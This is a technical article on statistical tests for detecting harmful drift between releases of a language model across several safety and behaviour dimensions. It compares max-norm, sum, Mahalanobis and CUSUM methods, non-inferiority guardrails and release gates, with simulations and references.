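Feng and colleagues combine two tests, one based on the sum of squares and one on the maximum. For each, they compute a p-value, the probability that an unchanged model would produce a result at least as extreme. They then take the smaller of the two. Taking the better of two results makes a false alarm more likely, so the threshold has to be stricter than 5%. Feng and colleagues prove that, on unchanged data with many dimensions, the sum and the maximum become independent. The probability that both p-values exceed a threshold c is then (1 − c)², and setting this to 95% gives

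c = 1 − √0.95 = 0.0253

The combined test therefore raises an alarm when either p-value is below about 2.5%, and each of its two tests has almost the same power as it would if run alone at the 2.5% level.

In simulations with 100 observations of 200 variables, Feng and colleagues spread a fixed total squared change across one to twenty of the variables. The power of the maximum fell as more variables shared the change, and the power of the sum rose slightly. The combined test matched the maximum when few variables had changed and nearly matched the sum when many had.

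They also tried the tests on two real data sets, and the maximum did better on one and the sum on the other. The first contained an online phone retailer's daily revenue and its spending on 164 search keywords over 98 days. They tested whether any of the keywords helped to explain revenue. The maximum gave a p-value of 0.006, the sum gave 0.14, and the combined test gave 0.011, so the sum alone would have missed the effect. The effect seemed to come from two keywords, since none of the tests found anything after accounting for them. The second data set contained monthly returns on 374 American stocks, most of which had earned more than a risk-free investment. In random samples of 100 months, the maximum detected this 52% of the time, the sum 86% and the combined test 83%.

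Li, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Power-Enhanced Two-Sample Mean Tests for High-Dimensional Compositional Data*, combine the p-values differently. They designed their tests for comparing the mix of bacteria in two groups of people. One of them uses Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the two p-values:

F = −2 ( ln p_max + ln p_sum )

An alarm is raised when F exceeds 9.49. Unlike the smaller p-value, F can raise an alarm when both tests give only moderate evidence. If both p-values are 0.08, neither is convincing alone, but F is 10.1. In one set of simulations, Li and colleagues compared two groups of 100 samples with 200 components each. They held the total squared difference constant and varied how many components shared it.

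| Components that differ | Maximum | Sum of squares | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| 10 | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| 40 | 33% | 86% | 87% |
| 100 | 16% | 52% | 51% |

Fisher's method was at or near the top in every row, although its false-alarm rate was somewhat too high, which slightly inflates its measured power. The sum of squares weakens in the last row because the data are proportions, which must add up to one, so a shift shared by many components partly cancels. Scores on separate behaviors don't have this constraint.

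The safer choice for an evaluator who can run only one test depends on the data. The sum did well in this table even when only two components differed. But when Li and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with a skewed one and kept the other settings, the sum detected the two-component difference only 34% of the time, while the maximum still detected it every time.

The independence result behind these methods requires many dimensions, but an evaluator with only ten can split the 5% false-alarm rate in half. Half goes to a test of the average, with a cutoff of 2.24 standard errors, and half to the max-norm, with a cutoff of 3.02. The overall false-alarm rate cannot exceed 5%, by the same argument as for Bonferroni. This pair of tests detects release A at least 68% of the time and release B at least 82%. The best single score for each release managed 76% and 89%, so the evaluator loses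 a modest amount of power on each release in exchange for a test that can detect both.

### Other compromises

In 2015, Fan, Liao and Yao proposed power enhancement, which adds an extra term to a sum of squares. The term is zero unless the change in some dimension exceeds a high threshold. On an unchanged model the term is almost always zero, so it hardly affects the false-alarm rate. When one dimension changes greatly, the term becomes large and triggers the alarm. The threshold must be high enough to exclude chance fluctuations, but this also excludes some real changes. Feng and colleagues point out that the threshold grows faster than √(ln d), so with enough data and dimensions the term stays at zero for some changes that the max-norm would detect.

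Higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin developed in 2004, counts dimensions instead of adding up changes. If nothing has changed, about 5% of the dimensions should have p-values below 5%, about 1% should have p-values below 1%, and so on. For each level t, the evaluator compares the number N(t) of p-values below t with the expected number, and takes the largest standardized excess:

HC = maximum over t of ( N(t) − d·t ) / √( d·t·(1 − t) )

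For example, with a hundred independent dimensions, an evaluator expects about five p-values below 5% by chance, with a standard deviation of about two. Fourteen would be an excess of 4.1 standard deviations, even if none of the fourteen changes came close to the max-norm's cutoff of 3.48. The method is meant for changes too weak to stand out individually and too few to move the total much. It is less useful with only ten dimensions.

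Simulations disagree about how well power enhancement and higher criticism work. Feng and colleagues found both weaker than a plain sum of squares in every case they plotted. Ma and colleagues found that power enhancement did about as well as their best test when very few variables had changed, and that higher criticism did about as well as that test when many had changed. The false-alarm rate probably explains part of the disagreement. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, both methods often raised false alarms far less than 5% of the time, and a test that raises too few false alarms will also miss real changes. Ma and colleagues corrected for this before comparing power, so their comparison is fairer.

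The best test in Ma and colleagues' simulations builds on Zhang's sum of the k largest squares. That sum generally had the most power when k matched the number of variables that had changed, which is unknown in practice. They therefore compute the sum for k = 5 and for k equal to several fractions of the number of variables, such as a half and a quarter, and combine the resulting p-values. This performed better overall than combining only the sum of all squares with the maximum, which makes sense because many changes affect more than one dimension but not all of them.

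### When the largest change is harmless

The largest standardized change may be unimportant. Suppose an evaluator tracks reply length along with nine safety behaviors. Length is easy to measure precisely, so a new version that writes slightly longer replies could show a change of 15 standard errors. The max-norm would then raise an alarm at almost every release. If the evaluator reports only M, the change in length would also hide a fall of 4 standard errors in refusing harmful requests.

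It helps to report every dimension that crosses the cutoff, since the Bonferroni correction already covers all of them. The evaluator can also leave harmless dimensions out of the maximum, which makes the test more sensitive to the others. If a list of a hundred dimensions is cut to the ten that matter, the cutoff drops from 3.48 to 2.81, and the chance of catching a 7-point fall rises from 51% to 76%.

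If only falls are harmful, the evaluator can ignore gains. The cutoff for ten dimensions then drops to 2.58, and the chance of catching release A rises to 82%. In the Gemma scores from *The Moving Target*, the largest of the five changes was a gain of 13.6 points in telling unsafe requests from safe ones. This gain was at least 2.7 standard errors, above the two-sided cutoff of 2.58 for five dimensions, so the max-norm would have flagged an improvement. A test for falls alone has a cutoff of 2.33, but the drop of 9.6 points in truthfulness might be only 1.9 standard errors. If the evaluator compared the two generations item by item and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the drop would be at least 2.7 standard errors and would cross the cutoff.

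The evaluator can also divide the 5% unequally among the dimensions. Suppose half goes to refusing harmful requests and the rest is split equally among the other nine dimensions. The cutoff for refusals becomes 2.24 standard errors, and the cutoff for each of the others becomes 2.99. A 7-point fall in refusals now crosses its cutoff 90% of the time, and the same fall in any other dimension does so 69% of the time. When the evaluator gave refusals half the weight in an average, the corresponding figures were 91% and 7%. An evaluator who guesses wrong about where the harm will occur is therefore far more likely to detect it with the max-norm than with the weighted average. These shares reflect only how much chance error the evaluator will tolerate, so the evaluator needs separate limits for how large a change is acceptable in each behavior.

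The max-norm is also more vulnerable than the average to a faulty measurement. If a scorer error lowers one of ten dimensions by 6 points, the max-norm triggers an alarm about 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the average. But the evaluator knows which dimension to check and can retest it with new questions or a different scorer. This second test covers only one dimension, so it can use the ordinary cutoff of 1.96.

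### Monitoring day by day

Evaluators who test a deployed model every day face the same choice between adding and taking the largest. For a single dimension, a standard tool is the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which builds up evidence from small falls that persist:

C(today) = max( 0, C(yesterday) + today's fall − k )

The fall is measured in standard errors, and k is an allowance, usually half the fall the evaluator wants to detect. While the model is unchanged, the allowance keeps pulling the CUSUM back toward zero. If performance drops by one standard error and stays there, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 climbs by about half a unit a day until it reaches its alarm level.

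With several dimensions, the evaluator can raise an alarm when the largest CUSUM reaches a certain level, or when the total of all of them does. If the evaluator uses the largest, each added dimension delays detection only slightly. Suppose the evaluator accepts one false alarm every 930 days on average. With one dimension, a lasting fall of one standard error takes about 10 days to detect. The same fall takes about 15 days to detect when it occurs in one of ten dimensions, and between 19 and 20 when it occurs in one of a hundred, so each tenfold increase in the number of dimensions adds less than five days.

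If all ten dimensions fall together, the total of their CUSUMs climbs by about five units a day instead of half a unit, so it gives a much faster warning. But the total needs a higher alarm level, because ten fluctuating CUSUMs add up to a positive number even when nothing has changed. When only one dimension falls, the total climbs no faster than that dimension's own CUSUM and must reach a higher level. The evaluator can also run both rules at once, allowing each half the false alarms, or add up only the few largest CUSUMs. Feng and colleagues expect their method of combining a sum with a maximum to extend to this kind of monitoring.

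## The case for Mahalanobis distance: judging change against normal variation

Mahalanobis distance takes into account that chance errors in different dimensions are often correlated, which an average, an L2 distance and a max-norm all ignore. Suppose one AI judge scores replies for both toxicity and rudeness, and it happens to score more harshly than usual on the day the evaluator tests the new version. Both scores will fall even though the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who knows that these errors tend to go in the same direction should be less worried if both scores fall, and more worried if only one does.

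### From L2 to Mahalanobis distance

The squared distance is

D² = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

where x is the drift vector, xᵀ is the same vector written as a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the squared standard error of each dimension. Every other entry holds the covariance of two dimensions, which is the correlation between their errors multiplied by their two standard errors.

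To calculate Mahalanobis distance, the evaluator first divides each change by its standard error. The second step is to replace these standardized changes with combinations whose errors are uncorrelated, and divide each combination by its own standard error. Finally, the evaluator takes the L2 distance of the result. If the original errors were independent, the second step changes nothing, and Mahalanobis distance is the same as standardized L2.

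With two dimensions whose errors have correlation ρ, the uncorrelated combinations are the sum and the difference:

D² = (z₁ + z₂)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (z₁ − z₂)² / (2(1 − ρ))

Errors shared by the two dimensions add up in their sum but cancel in their difference. At a correlation of 0.9, the sum has a standard error of 1.95 and the difference only 0.45, so a gap between the dimensions is much stronger evidence of a real change than a joint fall.

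When the model hasn't changed and errors are normally distributed, D² follows the chi-squared distribution that the L2 test uses. For two dimensions, the 5% cutoff is 6.0.

| Measured changes, in standard errors | D² if errors are uncorrelated | D² if errors have correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both dimensions fall by 2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| One falls by 2, the other stays the same | 4.0 | 21 |
| One falls by 2, the other rises by 2 | 8.0 | 80 |

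A joint fall of 2 standard errors no longer raises an alarm. One dimension alone would contribute 4.0, and the second adds only 0.2, because a nearly duplicate measurement provides little new evidence. The other two patterns are well above the cutoff. The max-norm would miss both, since no single change exceeds 2 standard errors and its cutoff for two dimensions is 2.24.

Mahalanobis distance also does not depend on some arbitrary choices, such as the units of each dimension or whether the evaluator records two scores or their sum and difference. If a test suite contains two nearly identical tests with nearly the same errors, L2 counts a change in both twice, while Mahalanobis distance counts it about once.

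### Skulls, bombsights and neural networks

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed the distance to compare groups of people by their skull measurements, and published it in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). Such measurements are correlated, since long skulls also tend to be wide, so adding up the differences would count overall size several times.

The statistician Harold Hotelling developed a test, now called Hotelling's T-squared, that uses the same squared distance with a covariance estimated from data. In 1947 he applied it to the testing of bombsights. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) credits this work with founding multivariate process control, in which engineers monitor several related properties of a product at once. They first study past samples to learn how the process varies when nothing is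 wrong. They then plot T-squared for each new sample and investigate any that exceed a limit. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* explains that industry was slow to adopt the method because the matrix algebra was laborious, but that computers later made the T-squared chart the most popular multivariate control chart.

The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with 20 groups of four observations on two properties, which have a correlation of about 0.92. T-squared, a statistic based on Mahalanobis distance, exceeded its limit for two of the groups, although separate charts for the two properties raised no alarm. Each property had an ordinary value in those groups, but the combination was unusual given the correlation.

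The basic chart judges each sample by itself, so it is slow to reveal small, lasting changes. Two later types, multivariate versions of the CUSUM and charts that track a weighted average of recent samples, generally do better, according to Bersimis and colleagues. When many measurements are strongly correlated, engineers often reduce them to a few principal components, uncorrelated combinations that account for most of the variation. They plot T-squared for those components and check the remaining variation separately. However, a component may mix many of the original measurements and have no obvious meaning.

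Machine learning researchers use Mahalanobis distance to detect inputs unlike those in a neural network's training data. A network that classifies images turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before choosing a label. Researchers calculate the average features of each class in the training data, along with one covariance matrix for all the classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a score that depends on a new image's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average, and an image far from every average is probably unusual.

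Mahalanobis distance is among the most effective methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in large image collections, but its performance varies widely between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary too much to fit the assumption that the data are normally distributed with one shared covariance. Rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 models. The chi-squared cutoff relies on a similar assumption when used to compare versions of a language model. That assumption is reasonable for rates based on hundreds of questions, but less so for rare behaviors, where a handful of replies can determine the score.

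### What correlated errors do to the two releases

In release A, one of ten dimensions falls by 7 points, and in release B all ten fall by 2 points. If the errors are independent, Mahalanobis distance detects these changes exactly as often as standardized L2 does. Suppose instead that the errors in every pair of dimensions have the same positive correlation, which the evaluator knows.

| Correlation between errors | Release A detected | Release B detected |
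|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 11% |

The change in Release A becomes easier to detect because the nine unchanged dimensions show how large the shared error is. If their scores have barely moved, a harsh judge or a server fault is unlikely to explain a 7-point fall in the tenth. The change in Release B becomes harder to detect because a shared error would produce the same pattern.

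Part of the loss on release B was avoidable. At a correlation of 0.2, Mahalanobis distance detected the change in release B 19% of the time, while the average detected it 47% of the time once the evaluator had corrected the cutoff. All the evidence of that change lies in the average of the ten changes. Mahalanobis distance also includes nine other combinations that contain only noise, and its cutoff has to allow for them.

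The same noise makes a concentrated change harder to detect as the number of dimensions grows. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten dimensions to a hundred cuts the chance of detecting a 7-point fall in one of them from 93% to 48%. The statistician Neil Timm similarly argued in 1996 that T-squared control charts are the best choice for detecting a general shift, but not a shift confined to some of the variables.

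An evaluator can adjust for correlation without summing across dimensions. The statistician Douglas Hawkins proposed predicting each variable from all the others and tracking the prediction errors separately. For model versions, the evaluator would measure how far each dimension's change is from the change predicted from the other dimensions. With a hundred dimensions and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, this removes about half the error variance in each dimension, so Release A's fall of 3.5 standard errors becomes one of 4.9. If the evaluator takes the largest adjusted change and applies the Bonferroni cutoff of 3.48, the chance of detecting the fall is 93%, compared with 51% for the ordinary max-norm. But an equal fall in all hundred dimensions would almost disappear after the adjustment, because most of the fall in each dimension could be predicted from the others.

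These gains all depend on correlated errors, which not every test suite has. If each dimension has its own questions and its own scorer, the errors may be nearly independent, and Mahalanobis distance then has no advantage over standardized L2. It is more useful when evaluators score several behaviors from the same replies or use one judge for everything.

### Which variation counts as normal

So far, Σ has described measurement noise, or how the measured changes vary when the model stays the same. An evaluator can estimate Σ with null tests. With this Σ, a large distance means the model has probably changed.

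An evaluator could instead calculate Σ from the changes between past releases. A large distance would then mean that the change from the previous release to the new one is unusual compared with past changes. Both versions use the same formula, and a reported "Mahalanobis distance" may be either, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose that scores for refusing harmful requests and accepting oversight have tended to rise and fall together across releases. Past changes in each score averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.9 between the two. In the new release, both scores fall by 8 points. If measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 2 points, each fall is 4 standard errors, and the squared distance based on measurement error is 32, far above the cutoff of 6.0. Relative to past releases, each fall is only 1.3 standard deviations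 and the two scores move together as usual, so the squared distance is 1.9.

Harmful drift that has been common in the past therefore counts as normal. The problem is worse if past releases have declined on average, because a control chart measures distance from the average of past samples. If both dimensions usually lose 4 points per release, another 4-point loss in each gives a distance of zero, so the model could become steadily less safe without triggering an alarm. This would be a serious weakness if fine-tuning tends to push models along one dominant axis, because the distance gives the least weight to changes along that axis.

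NIST likewise warns that a factory process can be "in control", meaning predictable, and still produce unacceptable output. Engineers use separate specification limits to decide whether a product is good enough, and a model evaluator would need something similar.

Comparison with past releases is still useful because it can single out the changes that deserve a closer look. Developers change models on purpose, so a sensitive test against noise will flag almost every release. In the same example, if refusals fell by 8 points while acceptance of oversight stayed the same, the squared distance would be 9.4, which is above the cutoff. The evaluator would have found that two behaviors that normally move together had not done so. As with L2, an 8-point rise in refusals would give the same distance.

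When engineers find the cause of an unusual past sample and expect to prevent it in future, they remove the sample from the baseline and recalculate the limits. In the textbook example, removing the two unusual groups put a third group above the recalculated limit, and removing that one as well raised the estimated correlation from 0.92 to 0.95. Evaluators could similarly exclude releases they judge harmful, but they would have to decide what counts as harmful without using the distance, and they would have even fewer releases from which to estimate the covariance.

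An evaluator can use the distance in both ways if they keep the two uses separate. A test against noise establishes that something has changed, and a comparison with past releases shows whether the pattern of change is unfamiliar.

### Estimating the covariance

The calculations above assume that the evaluator knows Σ. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it from data, and even ten dimensions require ten variances and 45 covariances. If there are no more samples than dimensions, some combination of the dimensions shows no variation in the data. The formula then divides by zero, so the distance is undefined.

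With only slightly more samples than dimensions, the distance exists but is unreliable. Some combinations will appear much less variable than they are, purely by chance, and dividing by their tiny variances produces enormous distances on an unchanged model. The cutoff has to be higher to compensate. For a new observation in d dimensions, when the mean and covariance come from m earlier ones, Bersimis and colleagues give the limit as

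cutoff = d(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − d)) × F

where F is the 95th percentile of the F distribution with d and m − d degrees of freedom. For ten dimensions, this has the following effect on release A, if the errors really are independent but the evaluator has to estimate the covariance.

| Null tests used to estimate the covariance | Cutoff for D² | Release A detected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 26,000 | 7% |
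| 20 | 59 | 31% |
| 30 | 35 | 43% |
| 100 | 21.5 | 59% |
| Covariance known exactly | 18.3 | 65% |

If the correlations are small, an evaluator with only 30 null tests would do better to ignore them and use standardized L2, which detects release A 65% of the time. Some evaluators may be able to run a hundred null tests, and those who score several behaviors from the same replies can also estimate correlations from the individual questions. But question-level data will not reveal errors that affect a whole run, such as a change in the judge. Null tests reveal these errors only if the evaluator spreads the tests across the conditions in which they occur.

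Past releases are scarcer. DeepSeek's ten documented chat releases give only nine changes between successive versions, too few to calculate a distance even in ten dimensions. Pooling releases from different developers would provide more data, but their models may not vary in the same way.

Statisticians have found ways around the shortage. Li, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T2 test in high dimension*, add a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the estimated covariance matrix S before inverting it:

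D²(λ) = xᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ x

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λI keeps every combination of dimensions from having a variance near zero. In the two-dimension example with a correlation of 0.9, the difference direction has a variance of 0.1. Setting λ to 0.1 doubles that variance, so the squared distance when the dimensions move in opposite directions falls from 80 to 40, while the squared distance for a joint fall barely changes, from 4.2 to 4.0. As λ becomes very large, the correlations stop affecting the result and the test approaches one based on plain L2. The regularized distance needs its own cutoff, which Li and colleagues derive for large numbers of dimensions and samples.

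They choose λ to maximize power against the kind of change the user expects, or combine several values when the user is unsure. Regularization makes the distance usable with more dimensions than samples, but does not make it especially sensitive to concentrated change. In their analysis of independent dimensions, tests based on the largest change still do better when very few dimensions have changed. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) recommends regularized Hotelling tests for strongly dependent data and also covers versions for data with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

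### Tracing an alarm to its source

Like an L2 alarm, a large Mahalanobis distance does not show which dimension has changed, and there may be no single dimension that looks unusual. In 1995, Mason, Tracy and Young proposed splitting T-squared into parts that engineers can interpret. The first part measures how unusual one variable is by itself. The second measures how unusual another variable is given the first, and each later part takes all the earlier variables into account:

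T² = T²(1) + T²(2 given 1) + T²(3 given 1 and 2) + …

*Identification of the out-of-control variable based on Hotelling's T2 statistic* (Lee, 2018) applies this to water quality data. Thirty earlier samples provide the averages and the covariance matrix for five measurements. One new sample has a T-squared of 26.1, above the 1% limit of 23.1. This T-squared value splits as follows.

| Part | Value | 1% limit |
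|---|---|---|
| pH | 0.96 | 7.85 |
| Phosphate, given pH | 9.32 | 8.17 |
| Nitrate, given pH and phosphate | 0.33 | 8.52 |
| Dissolved oxygen, given the previous three | 5.55 | 8.90 |
| Residue after evaporation, given the other four | 9.95 | 9.31 |

The sample has a pH of 6.07, which is 0.82 below the average. In the earlier samples, phosphate tended to fall by 0.047 milligrams per liter for each unit that pH fell, so the expected level at this pH is 0.081 instead of the average 0.12. The actual level is 0.18, which is 0.099 higher than expected. That difference is about 3.05 times the typical prediction error of 0.032, and squaring it gives the phosphate part, 9.3. By itself, the phosphate level is only 1.2 standard deviations above average, and none of the five measurements is individually out of limits. The sample is unusual because its phosphate is high at a pH where phosphate is normally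 low.

The split depends on the order of the variables. Five variables can be ordered in 120 ways, which together give 80 different parts, and ten variables give 5,120. A shortcut that Mason and colleagues published in 1997 checks individual variables first and then pairs, stopping once the remaining variables look normal. In the water example, it required calculating 25 parts and attributed the abnormality to the relationship between pH and phosphate. An older method by B. J. Murphy attributed it to every variable except nitrate.

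Lee also simulated three variables with correlations of 0.8 and shifted one of them by three standard deviations. In the full decomposition, at least one of the four parts that measure the shifted variable exceeded its limit in 99.8% of cases. Testing that variable alone detected the shift in 85.7% of cases, and Murphy's method did so in only 0.8%. Murphy's method first looks for a variable that accounts for most of T-squared by itself, and with strong correlations there may be none. The full decomposition had an advantage because it had four chances to detect the shift in each case. Lee notes that the limits for the parts do not account for engineers calculating them only after an alarm.

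Even a complete decomposition may not settle which dimension moved. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, one dimension falls by 2 standard errors and the other stays the same, for a squared distance of 21. The parts are 4 and 17 if the decomposition starts with the dimension that fell, and 0 and 21 if it starts with the other. In both orders, the larger part comes from the departure from the usual correlation between the scores. A shared error that lowered both scores and a real improvement that restored one of them could have produced the same result. Engineers need the individual changes to interpret the alarm, and NIST strongly advises them to keep a separate chart for each variable alongside T-squared.

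## The case for a separate limit on each behavior

An evaluator who keeps a separate record of each behavior can also set a separate limit for each one. With a limit of 5 points for refusing harmful requests, release A fails, and it would still fail even if the model had become much better at writing code.

The main argument for separate limits is moral. In a weighted average, a large enough gain on one behavior can always cancel a loss on another, and changing the weights only changes how large that gain must be. But people harmed because a model complied with a dangerous request do not benefit when it writes better code for someone else.

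Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, apply this idea to the choice between deployed systems. They separate failures that have a price, such as a refund paid by mistake, from failures that people can only rank by severity, such as a grave clinical error. The cost of the first kind is subtracted from a system's value. Each severe failure instead gets a cap:

pₖ ≤ εₖ

where pₖ is the probability of failure k per request and εₖ is the most the operator will accept. Operators compare the value of systems only after ruling out those that break a cap. Abbas and colleagues reason that adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number with no meaningful unit.

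A critic could reply that a limit also implies a strange trade-off between behaviors. With a limit of 5 points, a fall of 4.9 carries no penalty, while no gain can make up for a fall of 5.1. Few people's values change that abruptly. But developers who want to release a model have a motive to find gains that seem to outweigh a loss, and a limit set beforehand makes it harder to justify a release that way. An overall score can still weigh gains against losses when ranking the versions that meet every limit.

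### The max-norm as a special case

If xᵢ is the change in dimension i and Lᵢ is the largest acceptable fall, the evaluator raises an alarm when

max( −x₁/L₁, −x₂/L₂, …, −x_d/L_d ) > 1

If every limit is the same number of standard errors, so that Lᵢ = c·sᵢ, the alarm sounds when the largest standardized fall exceeds c. This is equivalent to setting a limit of c on the version of the max-norm that ignores gains. Limiting gains in the same way gives the ordinary max-norm.

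A cutoff on the max-norm sets a separate limit for each behavior, and these limits differ only because the evaluator measured some behaviors more precisely than others. With a cutoff of 2.81, a behavior with a standard error of 2 points has a limit of 5.6 points, and one with a standard error of 6 points has a limit of 16.9. If the second behavior is refusing to help with weapons, it gets the looser limit merely because the evaluator asked fewer questions about it.

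An evaluator who sets the limits directly could allow a fall of 3 points in refusals and a change of 15 points in how often the model uses bullet points. But if the standard error is 2 points, an unchanged model's refusal rate will still appear to fall by more than 3 points about 7% of the time by chance. The evaluator also has to decide whether the developer or the public bears the risk of a wrong measurement.

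### A tolerance, a significance test or a non-inferiority test

Under a fixed tolerance, a version passes if the measured fall is no more than, say, 5 points. This rule is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for measurement uncertainty, so a version whose true fall is slightly more than 5 points will pass almost half the time.

A significance test blocks a version only if the measured fall is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the evaluator names one safety dimension in advance and tests only that one at the 5% level, the test detects release A about 94% of the time, compared with 76% for the max-norm. Testing all ten dimensions this way would lose the advantage, because the evaluator would have to accept a 40% false-alarm rate or apply a Bonferroni correction.

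A significance test is easier to pass when the data are poor. With a quarter as many questions, the standard error doubles to 4 points, and the chance of flagging release A drops from 94% to 42%. A developer who wants a release to pass therefore has a reason to test it less.

A non-inferiority test, which regulators use for new drugs, reverses the burden of proof. The new version must show that any fall is smaller than a margin m. With a one-sided 5% test, it passes if

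x − 1.645·s > −m

where x is the measured change and s its standard error. With a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 2, the measured fall must be less than 1.7 points. A version whose true fall is 5 points passes 5% of the time, and the fall in release A passes less than 1% of the time. With a quarter as many questions, the measured score would have to rise by at least 1.6 points, so less testing now makes it harder to pass.

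Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared the three approaches in a simulation with 32 categories and 512 examples in each. One category fell by 2.2 points, beyond its limit of 2, and the other 31 improved by 8 points. A fixed tolerance released this version 41% of the time. A Bonferroni-corrected significance test, which blocked only falls clearly beyond the limit, released it 99.7% of the time, and a non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time. With just one category, the significance test released it 93% of the time. The correction is meant to prevent false alarms, so each added category made it harder to block a harmful version. The fall exceeded the limit by only 0.2 points, which no test could detect reliably with so little data, so the experiment shows how each rule behaves when the data are inconclusive.

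The next table applies one-sided versions of these rules to all ten dimensions of releases A and B. A release passes only if it passes in every dimension.

| Rule | Unchanged model passes | Release A passes | Release B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance of 5 points | 94% | 15% | 50% |
| Significance test for any fall, 5% each | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| Non-inferiority, margin of 5 points | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
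| The same, with 2.5 times as many questions | 90% | under 0.1% | 7% |

### Why passing every test changes the correction

The main drawback of the non-inferiority rule is that an unchanged model passes only 11% of the time, as the table shows. Each unchanged dimension passes its own test about 80% of the time, so ten independent ones all pass only 0.80¹⁰ of the time. For all ten to pass 90% of the time, each must pass about 99% of the time. That requires reducing the standard error from 2 points to 1.26, which takes 2.5 times as many questions. For dimensions where the measured rate is 90%, the evaluator would need about 1,100 questions per version for each dimension, up from 450.

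The evaluator does not need a Bonferroni correction, however. Suppose a version is unacceptable because at least one dimension has fallen by more than its margin. To be released, it would have to pass the test in that dimension, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine tests can only make a release less likely. This holds however the errors are correlated. Correcting anyway would block almost every unchanged version, because at 0.5% per test each of the ten dimensions would pass only 47% of the time.

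Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out this reasoning for experiments at the music company Spotify. When every test must pass, a good product has many chances to fail, so the correction belongs to the power of the tests. If G tests must all pass and the acceptable risk of wrongly blocking a good version is β, each test needs a power of

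1 − β/G

For ten tests and a 10% risk, that is 99% each.

Spotify calls the measures protected in this way *guardrail metrics*. For example, a team that wants people to play more music might use podcast listening as a guardrail, to check that the extra music does not replace podcasts. The company recommends a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test. It also looks for significant falls in any metric and for faults in the experiment.

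Success metrics need a Bonferroni correction because a lucky result in any one of them could be enough to count a change as a success. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the example of two success metrics and ten guardrails. Each success metric should be tested at 5% divided by two, since dividing by all twelve metrics would make the test needlessly strict. The 1,296 Spotify experiments Schultzberg analyzed had a median of four guardrails. Some were rollouts, in which a team already intends to release a change and checks only the guardrails, much as an evaluator might check a new model for harm. The correlations between metrics averaged only 0.09, so in these experiments multiplying the metrics' separate chances of passing gives a reasonable approximation of the chance that all of them pass.

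Schultzberg notes that a decision to abort an experiment requires a correction across all metrics, because any one of them could stop the experiment by chance. Similarly, a model evaluator has to correct significance tests to limit false alarms, but can leave non-inferiority tests uncorrected when the aim is to limit harmful releases.

### Release gates in software

Software teams often run automatic checks, called release gates, before a new version goes live. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for applications built on language models, with separate thresholds for five measures, including a safety pass rate of at least 95% and a task success rate of at least 80%. A score below 70% of its threshold leads to a rollback, and a smaller shortfall holds the release for a person to review. A safety pass rate of 70% would therefore go to a reviewer instead of triggering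 a rollback, which seems lenient for a measure that is supposed to allow almost no failures.

These thresholds are floors that do not depend on the previous version's scores. Task success was normally between 92% and 95%, so it could fall by 12 points without breaching its threshold. The gap was meant to keep changes in the test suite from triggering the gate, but it also leaves room for a real decline. An evaluator can use both a floor, which catches low scores, and a limit on change, which catches large drops.

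*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports a test of such gates on systems that sort customer service and IT tickets. Removing key safety constraints from the prompt cut policy compliance by 97 points on one set of tickets and 93 on the other, and the gates blocked both versions. Drops this large would also show up in most averages. A subtler change that biased ticket routing cut compliance by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other, and the gates blocked it too. But each set had only 60 tickets, so a 2-point drop is about one ticket, which is weak evidence that the system got worse.

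### The European comparison rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a benchmark-by-benchmark comparison. The comparison is in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), as the chapter is titled, lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the model meets three conditions. One is that its scores on relevant benchmarks "are all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Lower scores count as safer because the comparison covers capabilities that could be dangerous.

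A provider therefore cannot offset a higher score on one relevant benchmark with a lower score on another. The status also applies to each systemic risk separately, so a model may have it for cyberattacks but not for loss of control. The other two conditions are that the provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise and knows of no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. The last condition covers a model's tendencies and safeguards, which matters because a model can become more likely to help an attacker without becoming more capable.

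A model with this status does not need independent external evaluations for that risk, and its provider does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. Once the company had shown that the largest is safe, it could apply similar safeguards to the others without repeating the whole assessment.

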